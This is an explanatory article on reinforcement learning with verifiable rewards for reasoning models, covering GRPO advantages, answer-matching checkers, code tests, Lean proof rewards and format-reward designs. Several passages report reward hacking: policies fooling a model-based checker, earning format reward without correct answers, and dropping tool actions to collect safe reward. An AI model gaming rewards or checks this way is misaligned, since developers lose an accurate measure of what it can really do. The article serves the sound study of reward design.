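# Rule-Based Accuracy and Format Rewards for Reasoning Models, and the Difficulty of Rewarding Creative Writing

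## How rewards train a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program checks each response and returns a number, the reward. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known answer. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Training then makes responses like the ones that passed more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly to build reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

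The method needs a check that is practical to run millions of times and that stays reliable while training pushes the model to pass it. Mathematics and programming largely have such checks, but creative writing lacks them because no known program can reliably judge how good a short story is. Researchers who want to train models to write well have therefore turned to substitutes such as human readers, AI judges and written lists of criteria.

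### Policies, samples and updates

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses.

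Because sampling involves chance, one prompt yields different responses on different tries. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. A weak model might reach 77 on two tries out of eight and a wrong number on the other six, perhaps because it left out 19 or counted 1 as a prime. A short program can extract the final number from each response and return a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise.

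Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. For any response, calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the same book, Lambert writes the update as this direction multiplied by a score for the response, so a positive score makes the response more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. The training loop then draws new responses from the changed policy and repeats the process, often reusing the same prompts many times.

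This training does not require worked solutions. But the updates only raise or lower the probability of responses that the policy itself produced, so the policy must sometimes succeed before training can build on its successes. *STaR* (2022), which describes an early method of this kind, reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic. Training usually starts from a base model, which has only been pre-trained on a large body of text, or from a version that has had some further training.

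### Group relative policy optimization

The advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the policy's usual result on the same prompt, is a more useful score for the update than the raw reward. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, the update would reinforce right answers and leave wrong ones alone, and a right answer to an easy question would count as much as a right answer to a hard one.

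Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, estimates the usual result with a separate network called a value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and expensive to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the value model. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

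advantage = (reward − mean of group) / standard deviation of group

Two of the eight answers to the prime-number question are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with three times as much weight on each correct answer as on each wrong one.

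If a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer an outcome is within the group, the larger the magnitude of its advantage.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
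| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

When all eight rewards are the same, each equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. This happens whether the policy solves the problem every time or never.

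Hard problems often produce groups with no correct answer. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its tries, a group of eight responses will contain no correct answer about 66% of the time. For a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, this falls to about 4%, but the model must generate eight times as much text. According to Lambert's 2026 course slides, *Lecture 5*, developers usually address this by choosing prompts that the model solves on roughly 20% to 80% of tries and discarding groups in which every response passes or every response fails.

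The formula also means that only reward differences within a group affect the update. If a judge scores every response to a prompt half a point too high, the update stays the same because the mean rises by the same half point, but a judge that ranks the responses in the wrong order sends the update in the wrong direction.

The signal is also coarse, because the basic version of GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A correct final answer therefore reinforces the whole response, including any faulty or useless steps. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) names two basic limits of RLVR, this lack of credit for individual steps and the dependence on the policy finding a correct answer.

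Two safeguards limit how much training changes the policy. GRPO uses clipping, a method from PPO that limits how much credit a single batch can give for changing a token's probability. Many training runs also penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy of itself. This penalty keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones, which limits how much errors in the reward can distort the policy. According to Lambert's slides, developers often drop the penalty when they train on mathematics, but are bringing it back for models that carry out long tasks with tools.

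### Preference models and checking programs

This arithmetic is the same wherever the reward comes from. Before RLVR, the usual source for language models was human preference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train for goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula. Human raters watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons have a practical advantage over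 marks out of ten because people are inconsistent when they assign absolute scores.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained the model to imitate responses written by hired labellers. The labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Finally, they used PPO to train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

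A reward model of this kind takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The difference between two responses' numbers determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer one to the other:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

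RLHF was a clear success for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the reward was only an estimate of what people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models were right about 72% of the time when predicting the choices of labellers who had supplied the training data, and about 70% of the time for other labellers. Some of the errors reflect disagreement among people, since a single score can't match two labellers who rank the same pair in opposite orders.

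A program that checks whether the answer is 77 needs no labellers or training and gives the same result every time, but it covers far fewer tasks. Lambert's textbook contrasts the prime-number question with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good explanation has to be clear, accurate and complete, and there is no answer key to check it against.

Both kinds of reward are proxies, measurable quantities that trainers use in place of the goal they care about. A reward model's score stands in for people's judgement. A match with the answer key stands in for sound reasoning, although a lucky guess can also match. Reward hacking is raising the reward without achieving the intended goal.

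Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, before the term RLVR was coined. They trained a verifier to estimate whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, generated many solutions to each problem, and kept the one the verifier rated highest. Accuracy rose as they generated more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the wider search, which turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Reinforcement learning searches even harder for high-scoring solutions, because it trains the policy to produce more of them.

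### From maths verifiers to DeepSeek-R1

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier model on labels from a simple rule, which counted a solution as correct if it reached the right final answer. Later work used the rule directly, without a trained verifier. *STaR* had a model generate reasoning for many problems, trained the model on the reasoning that led to the right answer, and repeated the cycle. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) used the same kind of filter under the name "final-answer RL".

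*ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned the rule into a reward for PPO, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a response with no answer to extract, and in some runs 0.1 for a wrong answer that was a number. On the school problems that Cobbe and colleagues had published, one model, CodeLlama, reached 53.3% accuracy with this method and no new training questions, up from 43.6% with ordinary training on worked solutions. A month later, *DeepSeekMath* went back to a trained reward model for its GRPO runs, even though a program could check the answers to its problems.

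*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR in November 2024. It described a complete recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, and the last stage replaced the reward model of RLHF with a checking function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, and the rest gave instructions that a program could check the response against. In the largest version of the model, this stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3, although 3.5 points of that gain only recovered what the previous stage had lost. Adding a reward model's scores to the checked reward made results worse.

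Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They changed the name because many checkable tasks have no single true answer. For example, different programs can pass the same tests.

OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 but kept the details of its training private. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) openly described a comparable model, and DeepSeek released that model's parameters with the paper. DeepSeek's researchers applied GRPO directly to a base model, using rewards computed by rules, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, did very well on competition mathematics. They chose not to use trained reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs, and because retraining reward models takes time and computing power.

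The time needed to check each response matters because the run produced so many of them. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and training lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. A person who spent one minute checking each response would need more than forty years of full-time work.

Other developers quickly adopted the approach. In a December 2025 review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RLVR as the major new stage in training language models. As of late 2026, RLVR is standard for mathematics and code. *MInTRL* (2026) describes its spread to agents, which are models that use tools over many steps and are rewarded based on the outcome of the task. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a further extension to tasks with no exact check, where an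 AI judge scores each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Many current training runs combine these sources of reward, and Lambert now presents the sharp distinction between RLHF and RLVR as a teaching device that seldom matches practice.

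## Accuracy rewards: checking the final answer

An accuracy reward depends only on whether the final answer or program in a response passes a correctness check. For a question with a known answer, the usual rule is:

accuracy reward = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, otherwise 0

The model's final answer is checked against a reference answer, which is the correct answer stored with the question. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Some developers pick other numbers, but under GRPO a reward of 10 for every correct answer would have the same effect as a reward of 1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scale.

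The reasoning before the answer does not affect the reward. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark built from the Putnam university mathematics competition, gives examples of bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. One problem was to find the largest integer m with a certain property, in terms of a given number n. OpenAI's o1-preview argued only that m could be no larger than 2n, then answered n. Another problem was to find the absolute value of the solution to an equation. GPT-4o assumed that the value was 1, could not solve the equations that followed, and concluded that the value was 1. Both final answers are correct, so an accuracy reward would give both responses full marks.

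*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, points out that if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, meaning a bad response that the verifier accepts. Accepting that response is not an error if the goal is only a correct answer.

A process reward scores each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. DeepSeek tried this and gave it up. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step was right. Models did not label steps reliably enough, and labelling by people did not scale. The researchers also concluded that using a trained model to score steps inevitably leads to reward hacking.

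An AI judge gives its own assessment of a response, often on a scale, and can do this without a reference answer. A language model can also just check whether an answer matches a reference. DeepSeek used V3 this way for some questions when it assembled fine-tuning data for R1. This is still an accuracy check, because the reference determines what counts as correct.

### Matching a mathematical answer

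A mathematics checker has to decide whether two pieces of text represent the same answer. Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The reference answer is 1/2, stored as `\frac{1}{2}` in the typesetting language LaTeX. The model's response ends with `\boxed{0.5}`, where `\boxed` is the LaTeX command for drawing a box around the number.

The checker first extracts the answer. Prompts usually tell the model to box its answer so that a program can find it. The procedure in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) takes the last boxed expression in the response, which here is 0.5. If there is no box, it looks for the phrase "the final answer is". If that is missing too, it does not use the last number in the text, because a number from the middle of the reasoning could match the reference by chance.

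The next step is normalisation, which removes differences in notation. The program strips units, currency signs and thousands separators, and rewrites fractions and roots in a standard form. The routine in *Putnam-AXIOM* turns 0.5, 1/2 and `\frac{1}{2}` into the same string, so they match without any further step.

If the normalised strings still differ, the checker tests whether they are equivalent. *Entropy Regularization* converts both answers to numbers where it can, and accepts them if they agree to within 10⁻⁶. Otherwise, it uses computer algebra to subtract one answer from the other and simplify the result, and accepts the answer if the result is zero. *Putnam-AXIOM* does the same with SymPy, a free algebra program, which can verify that √2 × √8 equals 4. Both limit the check to five seconds, since some expressions would otherwise hold up the program. *Putnam-AXIOM* counts an answer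 that times out as wrong.

Either of these checkers therefore gives the answer 0.5 a reward of 1, but a simpler one would give it 0. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) labelled answers to the MATH competition problems by comparing only normalised text. It lists as a limitation that this check does not treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

The table shows how three tests would treat some other pairs of answers.

| Reference | Model's answer | Identical text | Numbers within 10⁻⁶ | Difference simplifies to zero |
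|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| 1/3 | 0.333333 | no | yes | no |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | no | no | no |
| (x + 1)² | x² + 2x + 1 | no | does not apply | yes |
| 180 minutes | 3 hours | no | no | no |

The designer has to decide how much rounding to allow. The answer 0.333333 differs from 1/3 by about a third of a millionth, so it passes in the table but would fail under the 10⁻⁹ tolerance that *SLMJury* (2026) uses for fractions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example in the last row to show that fixed rules handle context poorly. Stripping the units makes this case worse, because the program then compares 180 with 3.

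These routines are older than RLVR. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) extracted, normalised and compared answers in this way to grade a model on MATH. Adding SymPy raised measured accuracy by only about 1%, which suggests that comparing normalised text was enough to recognise most of that model's correct answers.

How a checker extracts the answer can matter much more. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes a public model ranking whose checker expected each answer inside one fixed sentence. Models that boxed their answers or worded the sentence differently got no credit. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrote a more flexible checker called Math-Verify and used it to regrade all 3,751 models. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324, and the scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled.

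Developers can now use such a checker without writing their own. *Reward Functions*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's training software, describes an accuracy reward function. In its example, the reference answer is 1/3, and the function returns 1.0 for a boxed 1/3 and 0.0 for a boxed 1/2. A separate function rewards the response's format.

### Running a program against tests

The verifier checks code by running it on each test input and comparing the output with the expected output. Comparing the code itself with a reference solution would reject most good answers, because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common.

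The result is only as reliable as the tests. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 as its best guess and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. It gives the right answer for any list that contains a positive number, such as 3, 8, 5. For −4, −2, −9 it returns 0, which isn't in the list. If no test uses a list of only negative numbers, the faulty program gets full reward.

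*DeepSeek-R1* used two kinds of programming task. Competition problems require a complete program that passes tests of correctness and speed. The policy has no access to these tests, so it can't copy the expected outputs into its code. Bug-fixing problems come from real reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each includes a description of the fault, the faulty code and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check parts of the code. The faulty code fails some or all of these tests, and the corrected code must pass them all.

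Competition websites often keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had to make its own for the 5,151 problems it collected from Codeforces and the 2,504 from AtCoder. Its researchers prompted an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write short programs that generate test inputs. They asked for large inputs that would make slow solutions run out of time, and for awkward ones, such as a long string of a single repeated letter.

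They then filtered the tests by running programs that people had submitted to the websites. They discarded any test that a submission known to be correct failed, and from the rest they selected tests that caught submissions known to be wrong. This checks the tests against real human mistakes, although a policy under training may make mistakes that no human competitor made. The paper describes this procedure for the data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 before reinforcement learning, but does not specify whether DeepSeek produced the tests for the reinforcement learning problems in the same way.

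Running code also takes time. DeepSeek scheduled its checks to overlap with other work so they would not hold up training. Checks for larger software engineering tasks took so long that DeepSeek did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning to those tasks.

### The training questions for R1-Zero

DeepSeek assembled four sets of questions that a program could check, all in Chinese or English.

| Subject | Questions | What the model must produce | Check |
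|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | a number, expression or equation | match with the reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | a program or a bug fix | tests |
| Science | 22,000 | one option from a list | match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | an option or a number | match with the reference answer |

The programming figure is uncertain. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 17,000 for competition problems and bug fixes together in its summary table, but 17,000 competition problems and another 8,000 bug fixes in its text.

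The mathematics questions come from contests ranging from regional competitions to international olympiads. Nearly half of the science questions are about chemistry, and most of the others cover biology or physics. The logic set mixes brain teasers from the web with software-generated puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues.

Multiple choice is the easiest format to check. Developers can prompt the model to end with a line such as "Answer: C", and a program then compares the letter with the key. The program doesn't have to judge whether two differently written answers are equivalent, but guessing succeeds much more often. DeepSeek's science questions have between four and eight options, so a random guess earns the full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time, while a random guess at a mathematical expression almost never does.

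### The R1-Zero experiment and its successors

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with these rewards to find out whether a model could learn to reason without worked examples. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate written solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that this stage had limited earlier reasoning models, because people often leave the checking and backtracking out of the solutions they write down. The prompt asked the model to reason first and then answer, with no advice on how to reason.

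Over the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek tracked the policy's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The average accuracy of a single response rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer among 16 responses raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

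The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not favour length. Three experts listed words that tend to signal self-checking, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the use of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the same training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

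The word counts are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. Longer responses tend to contain more words of every kind, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that checking made up a larger share of the reasoning. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, around the time the use of "wait" surged, and reports that accuracy and length both jumped at that point.

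It is also unclear how much of the reasoning was new. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether exposure to other reasoning models explained the result, its researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released a month before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. Copying from o1 is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the base model may still have learned self-checking from human writing. The starting model also matters, since DeepSeek's early attempts with two other small models produced no meaningful gains on the AIME.

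Other groups soon ran similar experiments at a much smaller scale. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and Math-Verify. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0. They then added a small language model to recheck every answer that Math-Verify rejected, which raised the average to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter. The questions and the algorithm were unchanged, so the further gain came from better answer matching. In other runs, however, the policy learned to fool the model that did the checking.

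Later checkers accept more ways of writing the same answer. *CWM* (2025), which describes an open model for research on code, accepts an answer if either Math-Verify or a second program finds it equivalent to the reference. The second program rewrites both answers in many ways and looks for a form they share. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses language models to compare complex answers, after finding that Math-Verify failed on most cases in the paper's benchmark. Rules still work well enough for ordinary competition questions with numerical answers that the choice of checker matters much less there.

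Some researchers do without the answer key. *Checking the Checkers* describes methods that reward agreement with the policy's own most common answer. These methods allow training on questions that nobody has solved, but they reward errors when the most common answer is wrong.

### Rewards for proofs

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. A problem that asks for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, already states the conclusion. There is no final answer to extract, so the reward has to be based on the argument itself, as *ProofVerifier* (2026) explains. Some researchers have avoided this difficulty by turning proof problems into questions with a short answer. An answer checker can then grade the responses, but it still doesn't check the reasoning.

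By late 2026, researchers could reward proofs directly. One way is to have the policy write them in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check that every step follows from the rules of logic. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it rejects it, much like the reward for a numerical answer. Lean rejects a proof with even one gap, so a guess like the one o1-preview made on the Putnam problem would receive 0.

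Lean also makes it much easier to reward individual steps, which DeepSeek found difficult. A Lean proof usually consists of tactics, commands that each carry out part of the argument, and Lean reports where an error occurs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards for single tactics. The policy can then get credit for the sound parts of a failed proof without a trained model having to judge them.

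*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes PRoSFI, a related method for logic puzzles in ordinary language. The policy sets out its reasoning in a fixed structure. Z3, a program that tests whether one logical statement follows from others, then checks the intermediate conclusions in order. The results determine the reward for the whole response.

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot certify that the statement means what its author intended. For example, division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so 1/2 equals 0, and Lean will accept a proof that any natural number multiplied by 1/2 is 0. The proof is valid, but most readers would take the statement to mean something else. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because anything follows from a contradiction.

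Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, since the statement may take a few lines and the proof hundreds. But if a language model translates thousands of problems into Lean for training, people may not check every translation, and a bad one can turn a hard problem into a trivial one whose proof still earns full reward.

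Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check, so researchers train language models to grade them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) had math experts score a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a grader that lists a proof's problems before scoring it, and added a check on whether those problems are real. A policy trained with this grader reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, less than a year after DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training.

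Graders can also work from a marking scheme. The instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) include a reference solution, a list of points to look for, and a direction to accept valid arguments that take a different route. The model then gives a mark from 0 to 7. This is close to how a human examiner works, and is much more like judging with a rubric than using a program to compare two numbers.

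A grader can still miss a flaw in a well-written proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) therefore runs its trained grader eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs approve it. The system scored 82.1 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of accepted proofs that are correct with the share of correct proofs that the system accepts. GPT-5.5, a much more general model, scored well below that at its highest reasoning setting.

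Requiring eight approvals makes the grader stricter with both correct and flawed proofs. If the runs were independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a particular flaw, all eight would miss it only 0.4% of the time. But a correct proof with a 95% chance of approval on each run would pass all eight only 66% of the time. In practice, the runs come from the same model, so if one misses a flaw, the others are more likely to miss it too. The chance that all eight miss it is therefore higher than 0.4%.

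## Format rewards: checking the shape of the response

A format reward depends only on whether a response has the required layout. A typical rule requires the reasoning to be inside one pair of tags, which are text markers that open and close a passage, and the final answer to be inside another pair or a box. A program returns 1 if all these markers are in place and 0 otherwise. It doesn't check the text between them, so a response with nonsense inside every pair of tags passes.

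The layout separates the reasoning from the answer, so developers can study the reasoning on its own or show users only the answer. It also puts the answer in a fixed place where the accuracy checker can find it.

*DeepSeek-R1* gave the accuracy and format rewards equal weight when training R1-Zero:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning inside a pair of "think" tags. The prompt template contains a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant, instructions to put the reasoning in think tags and the answer in "answer" tags, and then the question. DeepSeek limited the instructions to this structure so that its researchers could observe how the reasoning developed on its own.

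Other developers check more of the format than DeepSeek did. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the company Mistral, requires each response to start with an opening think tag and contain exactly one pair of think tags. After the reasoning, a mathematics response needs a boxed answer, and a programming response needs a marked code block that names its language. *REC-RL* (2026) trains a model to count the objects that match a description, and requires a third pair of tags for an estimated range. Like DeepSeek, it adds the accuracy and format rewards together.

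### Adding the format reward or using it as a gate

In an additive design, a response earns a reward for correct formatting even if its answer is wrong, whereas in a gated design it earns a reward only if both the format and the answer are correct.

Suppose a policy gives four wrong answers to a hard problem, two of them in the required layout. Under DeepSeek's additive rule, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the two well-formatted responses an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. The update trains the policy to use the layout but not to solve the problem. It also reinforces the faulty reasoning in the two well-formatted responses, because every token in a response gets the same advantage. Under a gate, all four responses score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

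Making the format reward smaller does not change this result, because GRPO cancels the scale. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 also give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The size of the format reward matters once the group contains a right answer. The next table shows a group with one right answer and three wrong ones, where a fully correct response earns accuracy and format rewards of either 1 + 1 or 0.9 + 0.1.

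| Response | Reward with equal weights | Advantage | Reward with format worth 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good layout | 2 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +1.72 |
| Wrong answer, good layout | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.49 |
| Wrong answer, good layout | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.49 |
| Wrong answer, bad layout | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.74 |

With equal weights, the update neither encourages nor discourages the well-formatted wrong answers. With the smaller format reward, it makes them less likely.

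*Magistral* uses the smaller values. A response gets 0 and no further grading if its format is wrong, 0.1 if its format is right, and another 0.9 if its answer is also correct. Mistral also changed the GRPO formula to divide advantages by their spread across many groups instead of within one. A difference of 0.1 in a group of wrong answers therefore stays small compared with differences of 0.9 in other groups.

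Format and accuracy rewards can be combined in many other ways. *FEVO* (2025), which trains models for finance, gives −2 for bad format without checking the answer, −1.5 for a wrong answer in good format, and +2 for a right answer in good format. *CAS* (2026), which trains a model to search for information, adds 0.2 for good format only when the answer is wrong, and subtracts 0.2 for bad format when the answer is right.

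| Design | Right answer, good layout | Right answer, bad layout | Wrong answer, good layout | Wrong answer, bad layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2 | 1 if the checker finds the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Simple gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Magistral* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| *FEVO* | 2 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| *CAS* | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 or 0.1 |

Of these designs, only the one in *CAS* scores every correct answer above every wrong one. Under the rules in *Magistral* and *FEVO*, a wrong answer that follows the required format scores higher than a correct answer that doesn't.

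### When each design helps

An additive format reward can help when right answers are rare, because it gives the policy something to learn from before it can solve the problems. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to turn written descriptions of multi-step decision problems into programs, and varied the weights of the accuracy and format rewards. Accuracy was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 41.7% after training on the accuracy reward alone, 48.5% with equal weights, and higher still with a smaller format weight. At equal weights, the model tended to write simple code that ran, which earned the format reward, without doing the harder reasoning needed for a right answer.

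*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result with a model that answers questions about long videos. The model could take actions before answering, such as requesting more frames from part of the video. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped taking actions. Answering immediately, even with a random guess, safely earned the format reward, while every action risked a formatting error and a reward of zero. The researchers dropped the format reward, but actions still had to be correctly formatted because a badly formed one already ended the attempt without an accuracy reward.

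Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the extreme case, in which the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. The example is hypothetical, but Verma reports that developers often raise the problem online. The book recommends multiplying the format and accuracy rewards instead of adding them, so that a response earns credit for accuracy only if its format is correct.

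A gate's weakness is that it can make rewards rare, because the policy must produce the right answer and the required layout in the same response. If 20% of responses have the right answer, 5% use the required layout, and the two are independent, then only 1% earn a reward. A group of 16 responses would contain at least one rewarded response about 15% of the time. With a checker that could extract the answer from anywhere in the response, about 97% of groups would contain one.

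This may explain why strict layout rules work badly for some base models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a plain accuracy reward with a rule that gave −1 to any response without the required layout. Under the strict rule, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. With the plain accuracy reward, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the layout from the start, but under the strict rule its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter later in training. The researchers argue that the penalty discouraged many correct attempts by models that could not yet follow the layout.

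Some models need no separate format reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer inside the answer tags and 0 for everything else. The prompt described the layout and supplied the opening think tag, and the base models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, already followed it often. With only the accuracy reward, they soon did so routinely. The researchers also warn that more complicated rewards leave more room for reward hacking.

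### Measuring how much of a gain is layout

An accuracy reward can therefore teach format even without a separate format reward, which makes improvements harder to interpret. A model that scores higher after training may be giving more correct answers, or giving the same answers in a format the checker can parse.

Scoring the same responses again with a more flexible checker can show whether a model's answers are wrong or just in the wrong place. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for several versions of a small model trained on school mathematics problems. Accepting numbers outside the required tags raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 points for five versions and by 9.2 points for another, which had often put right answers outside the tags.

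Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, used this approach to study a common claim about RLVR. Developers often find that a model trained on mathematics also scores higher on multiple-choice questions in other subjects, which suggests that its new skill transfers. These scores usually depend on an answer extractor, a program that finds the chosen option in the model's text. In Lyu's example, a base model and its trained version both give the correct answer, B, to a question about a runner's average speed. The base model states it in a sentence, while the trained model puts the letter in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong and the trained model right.

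Lyu generated responses from base models and from versions of them trained with RLVR, then scored each response in two ways. One score came from extractors copied from public code. The other came from a new extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. The format gain is the part of the improvement that disappears under the new extractor:

format gain = improvement under the public extractor − improvement under the new extractor

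On 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B improved by 30.6 points when scored with the box-only extractor and by 9.8 points with the new extractor. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported improvement.

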